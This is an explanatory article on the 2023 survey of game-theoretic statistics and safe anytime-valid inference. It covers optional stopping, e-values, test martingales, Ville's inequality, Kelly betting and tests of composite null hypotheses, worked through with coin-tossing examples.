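# The 2023 survey of game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference by Ramdas, Grünwald, Vovk and Shafer

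## Why early looks at data mislead, and what the survey set out to do

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (2023) is a survey article by the statisticians Aaditya Ramdas, Peter Grünwald, Vladimir Vovk and Glenn Shafer. It covers a family of statistical methods whose error guarantees hold no matter how often a researcher checks the data or when the researcher stops collecting it. The tests that most scientists learn assume a sample size fixed beforehand, so their guarantees fail if a researcher checks the results along the way and stops when they look good.

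### The ordinary test and its guarantee

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, the claim under test, which is usually that nothing interesting is going on, such as that a drug works no better than a placebo or that a coin is fair. The researcher then computes a p-value from the data. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, define it as the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis, and every other assumption behind the analysis, were true. Suppose ten tosses of a coin give nine heads. A fair coin gives a split at least as lopsided as nine to one, in either direction, in 22 of the 1,024 equally likely sequences, so the p-value is about 0.02. That is the probability that a fair coin would give such a lopsided result, though people often misread it as the probability that this coin is fair.

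By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis and call the result significant when the p-value is at or below a threshold, usually 0.05. The false positive rate is the probability of rejecting a null hypothesis that is true, and alpha is the highest rate allowed. Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when a stated alternative is true. If the coin lands heads 80% of the time, a test on ten tosses has a power of only about 38%. More tosses would raise the power, so adding data seems harmless. According to *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N*, researchers often see adding participants to a disappointing sample and testing again as a legitimate way to gain power.

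Optional stopping means deciding when to stop collecting data by looking at the data so far. Formally, this is described by a stopping time, a rule for deciding at each moment whether to stop, using only the observations so far. For example, "stop at the first p-value below 0.05" is a stopping time, but "stop when the p-value is at its lowest" is not, because you can't know which p-value is the lowest without seeing the later data.

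### How the errors add up

A researcher plans to toss a fair coin ten times, computing the p-value for the null hypothesis that it is fair after every toss and stopping if the p-value is 0.05 or below. The researcher cannot reject the hypothesis before the sixth toss, since even five heads in a row have a p-value of 0.0625. Six identical tosses have a p-value of 0.031, which is also the probability that a fair coin produces them. The next possible rejection comes at the ninth toss, where a split of eight to one has a p-value of 0.039. Some sequences with that split began with six identical tosses and have already stopped the experiment; the rest add 12 chances in 512, or 2.3%, to the probability of a false rejection. The tenth toss adds nothing. In all, the researcher wrongly rejects the null hypothesis 5.5% of the time, compared with 2.1% for a single test after the tenth toss.

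In 1969, Peter Armitage, C. K. McPherson and B. C. Rowe published figures of this kind for much longer series. They considered pairs of subjects, one on each treatment, with a 5% test after every pair. The table gives their results as reproduced in Ludbrook's *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (2003).

| Number of looks, each with a 5% test | False positive rate, normally distributed measurements | False positive rate, yes-or-no outcomes |
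|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.4% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 10.7% |
| 50 | 32.0% | 17.1% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 22.7% |

The first entry in the right-hand column is the coin calculation above. Yes-or-no outcomes give lower rates because counts move in whole steps, which usually puts the true false positive rate of a nominal 5% test below 5% when there are few observations. For ordinary measurements, the inflation is large from the start. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives 8% for two evenly spaced looks, 14% for five and 53% for a thousand. Patra and Jha's simulations are consistent with these rates, giving 37.6% for 100 looks at a two-group study.

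Ten independent tests would produce at least one false positive 40% of the time. Ten looks at one growing sample do so 19% of the time, because each look reuses the data from the one before. The rate still keeps rising with more looks, for a reason Robbins (1952) explained in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*. Take observations from a normal distribution with variance 1 and, under the null hypothesis, mean 0. The usual one-sided test rejects when the sum of the first n observations exceeds a√n, where the constant a sets the strictness. With a = 3.09, the false positive rate at a fixed n is about one in a thousand. But the law of the iterated logarithm implies that if the null hypothesis is true and sampling goes on forever, the sum will exceed a√n infinitely often with probability 1, however large a is.

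The test divides the sum of the observations by √n, so old observations matter less as the sample grows. Once the sample has grown a hundredfold, the original observations contribute a tenth of what they once did, and the ratio is close to a fresh draw from the same bell curve. An experimenter who continues long enough will eventually get a nearly fresh draw that passes the threshold. But each such draw requires multiplying the sample size, so even a thousand looks raise the false-positive rate only to 53%.

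Informal safeguards do not fix this problem. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) simulates a more cautious user, who stops only if the p-value is below 0.05 and a sample-size calculator, given the effect observed so far, also indicates that the sample is large enough. After 10,000 observations, that user's false positive rate is still more than twice the nominal 5%. However, *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* points out that continuing to collect data after a null result also raises the chance of detecting a real effect, so the harm to a body of research depends partly on how many of the tested effects are real.

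### Peeking in practice

Statisticians have complained about stopping an experiment when the results look good since at least 1940, when the probabilist William Feller criticized card-guessing experiments on extrasensory perception. He suggested that some of the impressive scores might have come from experimenters who stopped at a favorable stage. Feller also took long runs of matching symbols in card decks, before and after shuffling, as proof of poor shuffling. Greenwood and Stuart replied that such runs are inevitable in a deck of 25 cards with only five different symbols. The statistician and professional magician Diaconis sides with them in *Statistical Problems in ESP Research* (1978) and thinks Feller was confused. Feller's point about stopping still holds, because it does not depend on the shuffling. In 1954 Francis Anscombe gave this kind of stopping its best-known name, "sampling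 to a foregone conclusion".

Ramdas and colleagues argue that disapproval of peeking has had little effect. Their leading example is a 2010 psychology experiment on "power posing" by Carney, Cuddy and Yap, which appeared to show benefits from holding expansive postures. Carney, the lead author, later disavowed the conclusion, partly because of peeking. The team had run about 25 subjects, then 10, then 7, then 5, and checked the effect along the way. "It seemed like saving money," she wrote. If the team applied a 5% test after each batch, the false positive rate was above 5%, but below the 13% that Pocock gives for four evenly spaced looks, because the small later batches added little new data to each test. This inflation is not enough by itself to show that the finding was false.

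In an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists that John, Loewenstein and Prelec published in 2012, 56% admitted to having checked their results for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. This is a share of psychologists, not of experiments, so it gives no direct estimate of how many published results are affected.

Early looks were common in medicine too. Pocock reported on a questionnaire to the organizers of 50 cancer trials, of whom 40 replied. Thirty-three had analyzed results while the trial was still running. Of the 38 who answered a question about rules for stopping early, 22 had none and six relied on repeated significance tests. Few of these people were trying to deceive anyone. Pocock thought it unethical and inefficient to wait for every patient's result before drawing any conclusion about a cancer treatment, which is understandable when a trial takes years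 to recruit its patients.

### Older remedies

The simplest defense against optional stopping is to fix the sample size in advance and test once. Robbins recommended this but conceded that it would often be too rigid in practice.

Abraham Wald had developed a more flexible method during the Second World War. His sequential probability ratio test compares two hypotheses after every observation using the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under the alternative divided by their probability under the null hypothesis. The researcher rejects the null hypothesis if the ratio rises above an upper limit, accepts it if the ratio falls below a lower limit, and otherwise keeps sampling. The limits depend on the error rates chosen beforehand, and are roughly 16 and 0.21 for an alpha of 0.05 and a power of 80%. The test often needs fewer observations on average than a fixed sample,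 but the number has no upper bound, and an effect that lies between the two hypotheses can keep a study going for a long time. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests this is one reason the method never caught on in clinical trials.

Trial researchers instead adopted the group sequential test, which spreads a fixed false positive rate over several interim looks, up to a planned maximum sample size. Pocock's version uses the same stricter p-value threshold at every look, 0.0158 for five looks or 0.0106 for ten, to keep the overall rate at 5%. He illustrated it with a trial of two drug combinations for advanced lymphoma, treating it as if the organizers had planned five looks. At the last look, tumors had responded in 23 of 67 patients on one combination and 31 of 59 on the other, a difference with a p-value of about 0.04. That would have been significant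 in a single planned test, but it didn't meet the five-look threshold, and Pocock described the result as interesting but inconclusive.

Acceptance took decades. Gluud and Thorlund, in the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (2025), trace it through a long argument over how best to divide the error among the looks, through the arrival of usable software, and through guidance from American and European drug regulators in 1998. Later versions let the organizers vary the number and timing of looks but still require a planned maximum. A researcher who reaches that maximum with a promising but inconclusive result cannot enroll more patients and keep the guarantee.

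Some statisticians would deny that early looks at data mislead. Anscombe pointed out that conclusions drawn from likelihoods, or from Bayesian probabilities based on them, do not depend on the stopping rule. On that view, peeking affects the false positive rate but not the evidence, so the dispute is partly about whether a long-run error guarantee is worth having. Ramdas and colleagues accept that planned peeking does no harm to a Bayesian whose prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing any data, expresses real beliefs. They object to relying on this when using default priors chosen for convenience, especially those that depend on the sample size. With such priors, peeking is no longer harmless in tests of composite null hypotheses, which allow many probability distributions instead of one.

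### The survey and its sequels

In 1952 Robbins wished for methods "relatively insensitive to the effects of optional stopping". The 2023 survey describes methods that meet that wish by allowing researchers to look at the data early and changing how they measure evidence. Instead of a p-value, these methods use an e-value, which is the winnings of an imaginary bettor who stakes money against the null hypothesis at odds that would be fair if it were true. A gambler who cannot go into debt gains nothing on average at fair odds by choosing when to stop, so a researcher who stops while ahead gains nothing either. The methods are therefore anytime-valid, meaning that their error guarantee holds at every stopping time, including unplanned ones.

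Wald's test requires the researcher to set a stopping rule beforehand, and it can end by accepting the null hypothesis. The newer methods require no such rule, and the researcher may always collect more data if the evidence so far is too weak to reject the null. Ramdas and colleagues think this is closer to how scientists work. They cite George Barnard, who in a 1947 review of Wald's book wanted statisticians to take part in the deliberation after each batch of results, when an experimenter may stop, continue or alter the experiment. They also acknowledge that the safety may reduce power. In the simulation by Patra and Jha, with the same 100 looks, the e-value procedure they chose gave 2.2% false positives, well under its 5% ceiling. This may indicate some loss of power, because a test that uses less than its permitted error may miss real effects it could have detected.

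Ramdas and colleagues first posted the article in October 2022 and published it the next year in *Statistical Science*, volume 38, number 4, pages 576–601. Ramdas works at Carnegie Mellon University, Grünwald at the Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica in Amsterdam and at Leiden University, Vovk at Royal Holloway, University of London, and Shafer at Rutgers University. They wrote it because the subject had been a small niche of sequential analysis until about 2017 and had then grown quickly along several parallel lines. The article reviews results more than it proves new ones, and it refers the reader to earlier papers for many of its theorems, a good number of them papers by the same authors.

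The survey has eight sections and two appendices. It begins with an introduction and definitions, then gives general recipes for constructing a good bet, first against a null hypothesis that specifies a single distribution and then against composite ones. The fourth section covers applications. The fifth covers estimating quantities such as means, detecting a change in a stream of data, and problems where the data need not follow any standard family of distributions. The eighth section's topics include admissibility, the question of which procedures no other procedure can improve upon. The second appendix discusses the trade-off between safety and power.

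The field has since gained some of the marks of an established specialty. In 2024 the *New England Journal of Statistics in Data Science* published a special issue under the survey's title. Its six papers include an anytime-valid test for comparing survival times and a general method for detecting changes. In 2025 Ramdas and Ruodu Wang published a book, *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, the first in a new series called Foundations and Trends in Statistics. The same year, the International Conference on Machine Learning held a tutorial called *Game-theoretic Statistics and Sequential Anytime-Valid Inference*, which replaced "safe" with "sequential" and kept the initials SAVI.

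## E-values, test martingales and Ville's inequality

### The betting game

The methods in the survey grew out of a three-player game that Shafer and Vovk use as a foundation for probability theory. In each round, Forecaster announces probabilities for the next observation. Skeptic chooses a nonnegative payoff for each possible outcome and pays its expected value under Forecaster's probabilities. Reality then announces the outcome, and Skeptic collects the corresponding payoff. In a statistical test, Forecaster's probabilities are the null hypothesis, Skeptic is the researcher who tries to discredit it, and Reality supplies the data.

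Skeptic starts with one dollar and may not borrow. Her final wealth divided by her initial wealth is her betting score. Shafer (2023), in *Improving Data Analysis by Testing by Betting*, takes as a basic principle that a large betting score discredits the forecaster. He appeals to the common-sense idea that anyone who loses a lot of money betting on a subject is not much of an expert on it, rather than deriving the principle from a deeper theory of probability. The principle applies to any source of forecasts, including a weather model.

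Suppose Forecaster says that a coin is fair. Skeptic, who starts with $1, suspects that it favors heads, so before each toss she bets 20% of her current wealth on heads at even odds. Heads multiplies her wealth by 1.2 and tails by 0.8. After 60 heads and 40 tails, in any order, she has 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰ dollars, or about $7.50.

### E-values and p-values

An e-value is the value taken by a nonnegative statistic E whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution in the null hypothesis. Skeptic's wealth is an e-value because her expected wealth stays at 1 when she bets at even odds on a fair coin. Ramdas, Grünwald, Vovk, Shafer and Ruodu Wang agreed on the name in a video call in 2020. The "e" stands for both "expectation" and "evidence".

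When the null hypothesis is simple, meaning that it names a single distribution P, Ramdas and colleagues call a statistic with an expected value of exactly 1 a unit bet against P. Every unit bet is a likelihood ratio, and every likelihood ratio against P is a unit bet. Write p(x) for the probability of outcome x under P. The proof takes two lines:

- If E is a unit bet, the numbers q(x) = E(x)p(x) are nonnegative and add up to 1, so q is a probability distribution and E = q/p.
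- If q is a probability distribution that rules out whatever P rules out, the expected value of q/p under P is the sum of p(x) × q(x)/p(x), which is the sum of q(x), or 1.

In the coin example, staking 20% of wealth on heads multiplies it by 1.2 = 0.6/0.5 after heads and by 0.8 = 0.4/0.5 after tails. These factors are the likelihood ratios of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time to a fair coin, so the bet amounts to comparing the two. A researcher who places a bet therefore commits to an alternative hypothesis, even if she never states it.

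Large e-values are evidence against the null hypothesis, as small p-values are. Markov's inequality connects the two scales. Under the null hypothesis, an e-value E is nonnegative and has an average of at most 1. Its probability of reaching 20 is therefore at most 1/20, since a higher probability would push the average above 1. More generally, E reaches 1/alpha with probability at most alpha. Rejecting the null hypothesis when E is at least 20 therefore keeps the false positive rate within 5%, and 1/E is a valid p-value.

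The p-value 1/e is usually conservative. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, 1/e is about 0.13, while the ordinary one-sided p-value, the probability that a fair coin gives at least 60 heads, is about 0.028. The ordinary test rejects at the 5% level, but Skeptic does not, because she has $7.50 and needs $20. To have $20 after the hundredth toss, she would need at least 63 heads, which a fair coin gives only 0.6% of the time. Even so, Ramdas and Wang (2024) prove in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* that no other conversion valid for all e-values gives smaller p-values.

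They attribute the gap to hindsight. If a bookmaker sells tickets for a dollar each, and a ticket marked r pays 1/r dollars when the p-value turns out to be r or less, then each ticket is a fair bet or worse. After 60 heads, the best ticket was the one marked 0.028, which pays $35, but nobody could have known that beforehand. Treating 1/p as an e-value would mean claiming the winnings from the best ticket, and if the p-value is uniformly distributed under the null hypothesis, the expected value of 1/p is infinite. A legitimate conversion has to discount for the hindsight. Ramdas and Wang list several, including 1/√p − 1, which turns a p-value of 0.028 into an e-value of 4.9.

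An advantage of the e-value is that it does not depend on when the experimenter planned to stop. Ramdas and Wang imagine a scientist who receives a record of eight tosses, all heads except the third, without being told why the tossing stopped. If the plan was to toss eight times, the p-value is 0.035. If the plan was to stop after five heads in a row, it is 0.078, the probability of getting such a run within eight tosses. The e-value, which is Skeptic's wealth, is 1.2⁷ × 0.8, or about $2.87, under either plan. This works only if the record is complete, because deleting tails would make the e-value misleading too.

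Ramdas and Wang describe e-values using a scale that Harold Jeffreys devised for likelihood ratios. Values from about 3.2 to 10 are substantial evidence, from 10 to 32 strong, from 32 to 100 very strong, and above 100 decisive. On this scale $7.50 is substantial evidence against the fair coin. The labels are only conventions, and rejecting at 10 because it counts as strong evidence guarantees a false positive rate of at most 10%, not 5%.

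### Ville's inequality

Skeptic finds her $7.50 promising and decides to toss another 100 times. If she gets 60 heads again, her wealth grows by another factor of 7.5, to about $56, well past the threshold. But she chose to continue because of the first result, and that kind of decision invalidates an ordinary p-value.

A test martingale is a sequence of nonnegative amounts that starts at 1 and whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, always equals the current value. Skeptic's wealth is an example if the coin is fair. When she has w dollars, she is equally likely to have 1.2w or 0.8w after the next toss, so her expected wealth is w. In a test supermartingale, the expected next value may also be lower than the current one, as it is for a bettor who faces unfavorable odds.

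The stake may change from round to round. In his tutorial slides, *Game-theoretic statistics & sequential anytime-valid inference (SAVI)*, Ramdas (2025) describes a woman who bets that she can tell espresso poured into milk from milk poured into espresso. She stakes 20% of her dollar on the first cup and loses, then stakes 40% of the remaining 80 cents on the second and wins, leaving her with $1.12. If she cannot taste the difference, her wealth is a test martingale for any choice of stakes, as long as she sets each one before learning the answer.

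Fair odds do not mean that a typical bettor breaks even. With 50 heads in 100 tosses, Skeptic is down to 13 cents, and only rare lucky runs keep the average at a dollar. In 1939, Jean Ville proved a limit on how often such luck can go far. Under the null hypothesis, a test martingale ever reaches 1/alpha with probability at most alpha. The proof is short:

1. Choose a number of tosses n, and let the bettor stop betting as soon as her wealth reaches 1/alpha. Her wealth then stays where it is.
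2. Betting nothing is also fair, so this stopped wealth is still a test martingale, and its expected value after n tosses is 1. For a supermartingale it is at most 1.
3. By Markov's inequality, the stopped wealth is at least 1/alpha after n tosses with probability at most alpha. This happens exactly when the original wealth reached 1/alpha at some point during those n tosses.
4. The same bound holds for every n, so it also holds if the tossing never ends.

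Ville's inequality gives the same 5% bound for unlimited looks that Markov's inequality gives for a single look, but the bound is much closer to the true probability when the looks are unlimited. If the coin is fair, Skeptic has $20 or more at the hundredth toss only 0.6% of the time, but the probability that she ever reaches $20 is between 4.2% and 5%. Her wealth at the first crossing must be less than $24, because it was below $20 one toss earlier. In runs that never cross, her wealth shrinks toward zero, so the runs that cross must account for all of her expected wealth of $1, and their probability must therefore be at least 1/24. Ramdas and colleagues call the amount by which her wealth exceeds the threshold at the crossing "overshoot" and say that it is often considered a minor effect. In a simulation by Ramdas and Wang, a bettor with the same stakes who rejected at $20 and gave up at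 5 cents wrongly rejected 4% of fair coins.

The guarantee holds even if a researcher stops for any reason, such as being ahead, running out of grant money or seeing a competitor publish first. She rejects the null hypothesis only if she stops with at least $20, and Ville's inequality already bounds the probability that her wealth ever reaches $20 when the null is true.

Skeptic can keep betting after she reaches the threshold. Suppose that after 120 heads in 200 tosses she bets on another 50 tosses and gets only 22 heads. Her wealth falls from $56 to about $6, but her rejection at the 5% level stands because she reached $20. The reciprocal of her highest wealth so far is an anytime-valid p-value, meaning that under the null hypothesis the probability that it ever falls to alpha or below is at most alpha. Here it is at most 1/56, or 0.018. The highest wealth is not itself an e-value, since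 no one can reliably stop at the peak without knowing the future. Shafer would therefore put her betting score at 6: "You do not have the money if you kept betting and lost it."

Shafer also thinks that people, including himself, have sometimes read too much into Ville's inequality. The theorem assumes a betting strategy and a sequence of observations that are both specified in advance, but scientists often think up the next experiment after seeing the results of the last. To cover this with standard probability theory, the null hypothesis might have to include probabilities for what the researchers would think of next. In the game, Forecaster only has to give probabilities for the next observation before Skeptic bets on it. Shafer therefore uses his betting principle, instead of the theorem, to justify improvising. The disagreement is more about justification than arithmetic, since either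 way the researcher multiplies her wealth by the result of each new bet.

### Choosing the bet

The false positive guarantee holds for any stake, but the time it takes to detect a biased coin depends heavily on the stake. Maximizing expected wealth is a poor way to choose it. If heads has a probability of 0.6, Skeptic would maximize her expected wealth by staking everything on heads at every toss. Her expected wealth after 100 tosses would be about $83 million, but she would have nothing unless all 100 tosses landed heads, which has a probability of less than one in 10²².

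In 1956, John L. Kelly proposed maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth instead. Each bet multiplies wealth by some factor, so the logarithms of these factors add, and by the law of large numbers their average approaches its expected value. If heads has probability p and Skeptic stakes a fraction λ of her wealth on heads, the expected logarithm per toss is p log(1 + λ) + (1 − p) log(1 − λ). This is largest when λ = 2p − 1, which is 20% for p = 0.6. The table compares this stake with others, using natural logarithms.

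| Stake on heads | Wealth after 60 heads in 100 tosses | Expected logarithmic growth per toss if heads has probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $4.50 | 0.015 |
| 20% | $7.49 | 0.020 |
| 40% | $0.78 | −0.002 |
| 80% | $0.0000000000002 | −0.29 |
| 100% | $0 | minus infinity |

The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so at a growth of 0.020 per toss Skeptic needs roughly 150 tosses to reach $20. Ramdas and Wang's simulated bettor averaged only 139 because it gave up at 5 cents, which cut short some unlucky runs. In 1961, Leo Breiman gave another reason to use the logarithm. Maximizing its expected value also nearly minimizes the expected time to reach a very high threshold.

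The last row of the table shows why a bettor should never stake everything. A single tail leaves her with zero, and because every later bet multiplies her wealth, it stays at zero whatever the later evidence. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm". A logarithmic criterion rules it out, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

The same reasoning works beyond coins. If P is the null hypothesis and Q a single alternative, the likelihood ratio q/p has the highest expected logarithm under Q of any e-value, a property known as growth-rate optimality. Any other unit bet has the form r/p for some distribution r. Its expected logarithm minus that of q/p equals the expected value of log(r/q) under Q, which cannot exceed the logarithm of the expected value of r/q. That expected value is at most 1, so the difference is never positive. In section 3.1 of the survey's preprint, Ramdas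 and colleagues twice write this ratio inverted, as dP/dQ instead of dQ/dP. With the inverted ratio, Skeptic would have 13 cents left after 60 heads in 100 tosses.

Growth-rate optimality depends on having the right alternative. If heads has a probability of 0.55, a 20% stake has an expected growth of almost exactly zero, so Skeptic could toss for a very long time without gaining much. A 10% stake would get her to $20 in about 600 tosses. Some investors who follow Kelly stake only half of what his formula recommends when they are unsure of their probabilities. If heads does have a probability of 0.6, halving the stake reduces growth by only a quarter.

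### Combining e-values

The average of several e-values for the same null hypothesis is also an e-value, even if they come from the same data, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. Suppose Skeptic does not know which side the coin favors. She can put 50 cents on the strategy that stakes 20% on heads and 50 cents on the one that stakes 20% on tails. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the second strategy has lost nearly everything, but she still has about $3.75 in total. If she splits her dollar equally between two strategies, she will always have at least half of what she would have had by putting it all on the better one. She can also divide the dollar among strategies with different stakes. The weights need not be equal, but she must choose them before seeing the data.

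Multiplying e-values builds up evidence faster, but the product is not always an e-value. It is one if the e-values are independent or, more generally, if each has an expected value of at most 1 given the ones before it, a condition that this report calls sequential validity. For example, if one laboratory gets 60 heads in 100 tosses and a second decides to toss the coin another 100 times because of that result, the two can multiply their e-values, because the first result affected only the decision to toss again and not how the coin landed.

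Squaring Skeptic's $7.50 counts the same tosses twice. The result is about 56, as it would be after a second, equally successful experiment, but the square is not an e-value because its expected value for 100 tosses of a fair coin is 1.04¹⁰⁰, or about 50, when it should be at most 1.

### Bets placed after the outcome

All these guarantees assume that each bet comes before its outcome. A researcher who breaks this rule can manufacture evidence with e-values as easily as with p-values. Ramdas and colleagues use the term "e-hacking" for trying many betting strategies on the same data and reporting only the most profitable. They think some people will inevitably do this, but hope the rule against betting on a known outcome is clear enough, even to laypeople, to make the abuse more obvious.

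The coin example would be suspicious if Skeptic had not announced her stake in advance, because 20% is the stake that earns the most on 60 heads in 100 tosses. If she always picked the best stake and side after seeing 100 tosses of a fair coin, her supposed wealth would average about $13 instead of $1. Shafer's remedy for trying several strategies is to divide their total final wealth by their total initial wealth. For the five stakes in the table, this gives a betting score of about 2.6.

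Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data, also helps. Ramdas and colleagues suggest that a journal could require the bet to maximize expected logarithmic growth, so that editors could work out the alternative it implies. An editor who saw a planned stake of 20% would know that the alternative was a 60% coin, and could reject the plan if that was implausible. If it was plausible and interesting, the editor could agree to publish the study before anyone tossed the coin.

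## Composite hypotheses and the joining of separate lines of research

### Why composite null hypotheses are harder

So far Skeptic has bet against one exact claim, that the coin is fair. Most scientific null hypotheses are composite, meaning that they allow more than one probability distribution. The hypothesis that a drug has no effect allows many possible recovery rates without the drug, and the hypothesis that the average change is zero allows different amounts of variation in the measurements. An e-value for a composite null hypothesis must have an expected value of at most 1 under every distribution the hypothesis allows.

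Sometimes this requires no change to Skeptic's bet. If Forecaster claims only that heads has a probability of at most 0.5, Skeptic can keep staking 20% of her wealth on heads. When heads has probability p, the stake multiplies her wealth by 0.8 + 0.4p on average, which is at most 1 for every p up to 0.5.

Now suppose the null hypothesis is that the tosses are independent and that heads has the same probability p every time, where p could be anything. Skeptic suspects that the coin tends to alternate. She wants to buy a one-dollar ticket on the next toss that pays a dollars after heads and b dollars after tails. Its expected payoff, pa + (1 − p)b, must not exceed one dollar for any p. Setting p to 1 and then to 0 shows that neither a nor b can exceed 1, so the ticket never pays more than it costs. Earlier tosses do not change this, because after any mixture of heads and tails p could still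 be extremely close to 0 or 1. Skeptic therefore cannot make money from these tickets, even if the coin alternates a thousand times.

Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021), in *Testing exchangeability*, trace the problem to a property they call fork-convexity. If a bettor's wealth is a supermartingale under two distributions, it is also a supermartingale under any distribution that follows the first and then switches to the second. Switching between a coin that always lands heads and one that always lands tails can produce any sequence, including strict alternation. So if a bettor cannot expect to gain under any constant p, the same is true under every distribution on sequences of heads and tails.

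### Many games at once

Skeptic can get around this by playing a separate game for every value of p. She starts each game with one dollar and bets against a forecaster who quotes that game's p for every toss. All the games use the same tosses, but she may bet differently in each. After every toss she reports her wealth in the game where she has the least money. The reported amounts form an e-process, a sequence of statistics that gives an e-value at every stopping time.

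If the null hypothesis is true, one of the games uses the true p, though nobody knows which. Skeptic's wealth in that game is a test martingale, so it is an e-value at any stopping time and satisfies Ville's inequality. Her lowest wealth across all the games is never higher than her wealth in that one, so it has the same guarantees.

In 2020, Larry Wasserman, Ramdas and Sivaraman Balakrishnan published a general recipe for the bets, called universal inference. Skeptic chooses one alternative distribution q and uses it in every game. Her wealth against p is then the likelihood ratio q/p, which is lowest for the p that fits the data best. The e-process is therefore

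E = q(data) / (the highest probability that any distribution in the null hypothesis gives the data).

Skeptic may average over many distributions to form the alternative, or keep re-estimating the alternative, as long as her probabilities for each toss depend only on earlier tosses.

For the alternating coin, let q treat the first toss as fair and make each later toss differ from the one before with probability s. Skeptic does not know s, so she spreads her dollar uniformly over all values from 0 to 1. Ten strictly alternating tosses contain nine switches, and the average of s⁹ over those values is 1/10. The numerator is therefore (1/2)(1/10). With five heads in ten tosses, the best-fitting p is 1/2, which gives the sequence a probability of (1/2)¹⁰. The result is

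E = (1/2)(1/10) / (1/2)¹⁰ = 51.2,

which is above 20 and rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level. Skeptic would already have reached 26.9 at the ninth toss. If she had bet everything on strict alternation and guessed the first toss correctly, she would have 1,024, but a single repeat would have left her with nothing. With the mixture, a sequence with one repeat and five heads still leaves her with 5.7.

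Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues use a slightly different mixture, with separate probabilities of heads after heads and heads after tails. It would give about 34 for the same ten tosses. They applied it to 4,404 days of rainfall records from North London and rejected the hypothesis that the order of wet and dry days was irrelevant. The e-process was not designed to detect a change in the probability of heads, but it passed 10²⁰ when that probability rose from 0.1 to 0.4 halfway through 10,000 independent tosses. It fails on a coin that repeats two heads and two tails forever. This coin switches half the time, so a bettor who looks only one toss back sees nothing unusual, and the e-process shrinks to zero.

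### Choosing the denominator

Universal inference is conservative because it compares the alternative with the best-fitting member of the null hypothesis. Two more familiar statistics treat the hypotheses symmetrically. The generalized likelihood ratio uses the best fit for each hypothesis, and a Bayes factor averages over a prior for each. The table shows what each method gives after only two tosses in the alternating-coin problem, using uniform priors. The last row shows a method explained below.

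| Method | Value after a repeat | Value after a switch | Expected value if the coin is fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized likelihood ratio | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| Bayes factor | 0.75 | 1.50 | 1.125 |
| Universal inference | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.625 |
| Reverse information projection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The top two are not e-values, because Skeptic would make money on average if the coin were fair. The Bayes factor has an expected value of 1 if p is drawn from the uniform prior, but an e-value must have an expected value of at most 1 for every p. Universal inference is valid but conservative, since its expected value is well below 1.

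Reverse information projection, which Grünwald, Rianne de Heide and Wouter Koolen introduced to this field in 2019, finds the weighted average of the distributions in the null hypothesis that is closest to q. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the expected logarithm of the likelihood ratio when q is true. Dividing q by this closest average, p*, gives an e-value for the whole null hypothesis, and no other e-value has a higher expected logarithm under q. For two tosses, Skeptic's q gives each of the four sequences a probability of 1/4, as a fair coin does, so the closest distribution is the fair coin and the e-value is 1 for every sequence.

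For a fixed batch of data and the same q, the projection never gives a smaller e-value than universal inference, because an average cannot fit the data better than the best-fitting distribution. But recalculating the projection after each toss does not always give an e-process. After three tosses in this example, the e-value is 1.5 for strict alternation, 1 for three identical tosses and 0.75 for anything else. Suppose the probability of heads, p, is 0.9 and Skeptic takes a third toss only if the first two are heads and then tails. This happens with probability 0.09, and her expected e-value is then 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 0.75, or about 1.43. Otherwise she stops with an e-value of 1. Her overall expected e-value is about 1.04, which is above the maximum of 1 allowed for an e-process.

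This suggests using the projection when researchers analyze complete batches, whose e-values they can multiply, and universal inference when they want to monitor every observation. In some problems, including the t-test, the projection does give an e-process, and then it is better for both purposes. But the projection can be hard to compute. Ramdas and colleagues report simple formulas for some problems but only a slow algorithm for others.

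The original theorem also needed technical conditions. Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2024) remove them all in *The numeraire e-variable and reverse information projection*. For any null hypothesis and any single alternative Q, they prove that there is an essentially unique e-value X* such that the ratio X/X* has an expected value of at most 1 under Q for every other e-value X. This means that no other bet has a positive expected profit under Q when measured in units of X*. They call X* the numeraire, the finance term for the asset in which all others are measured. It has the highest expected logarithm under Q, and it equals q/p* whenever the older theorem applies. The new theorem also covers null hypotheses so broad that their distributions have no common density, which makes ordinary likelihood ratios unavailable. It guarantees that the best bet exists but does not always provide a way to calculate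 it.

### Hiding some of the data

Vovk found another way to test whether the order of observations matters. His method computes a conformal p-value for each new observation, which measures how unusual that observation is compared with the earlier ones. If every ordering of the data is equally likely, and a random draw breaks ties, these p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Skeptic sees only the p-values, so she faces a simple null hypothesis and can bet against it in the usual way. Her wealth is called a conformal test martingale.

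The method's guarantee is narrower, however. It covers stopping rules based on the p-values, but not rules that also use the original data. In experiments with yes-or-no data, Vovk and two colleagues found the method less powerful than the e-process of Ramdas, Ruf and their co-authors, but the method works for any kind of observation.

Discarding some of the information in the data does not always reduce power. In a t-test, the null hypothesis is composite because the spread of the measurements is unknown. Dividing every measurement by the size of the first removes the unknown spread and leaves a simple null hypothesis. The resulting e-process grows as fast as any that uses the full data, but the researcher must still base the decision to stop on the rescaled measurements alone.

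### Where the ideas came from

According to Ramdas and colleagues, there was no general theory for composite null hypotheses until 2017, when several proposals from researchers with different aims appeared "almost out of the blue".

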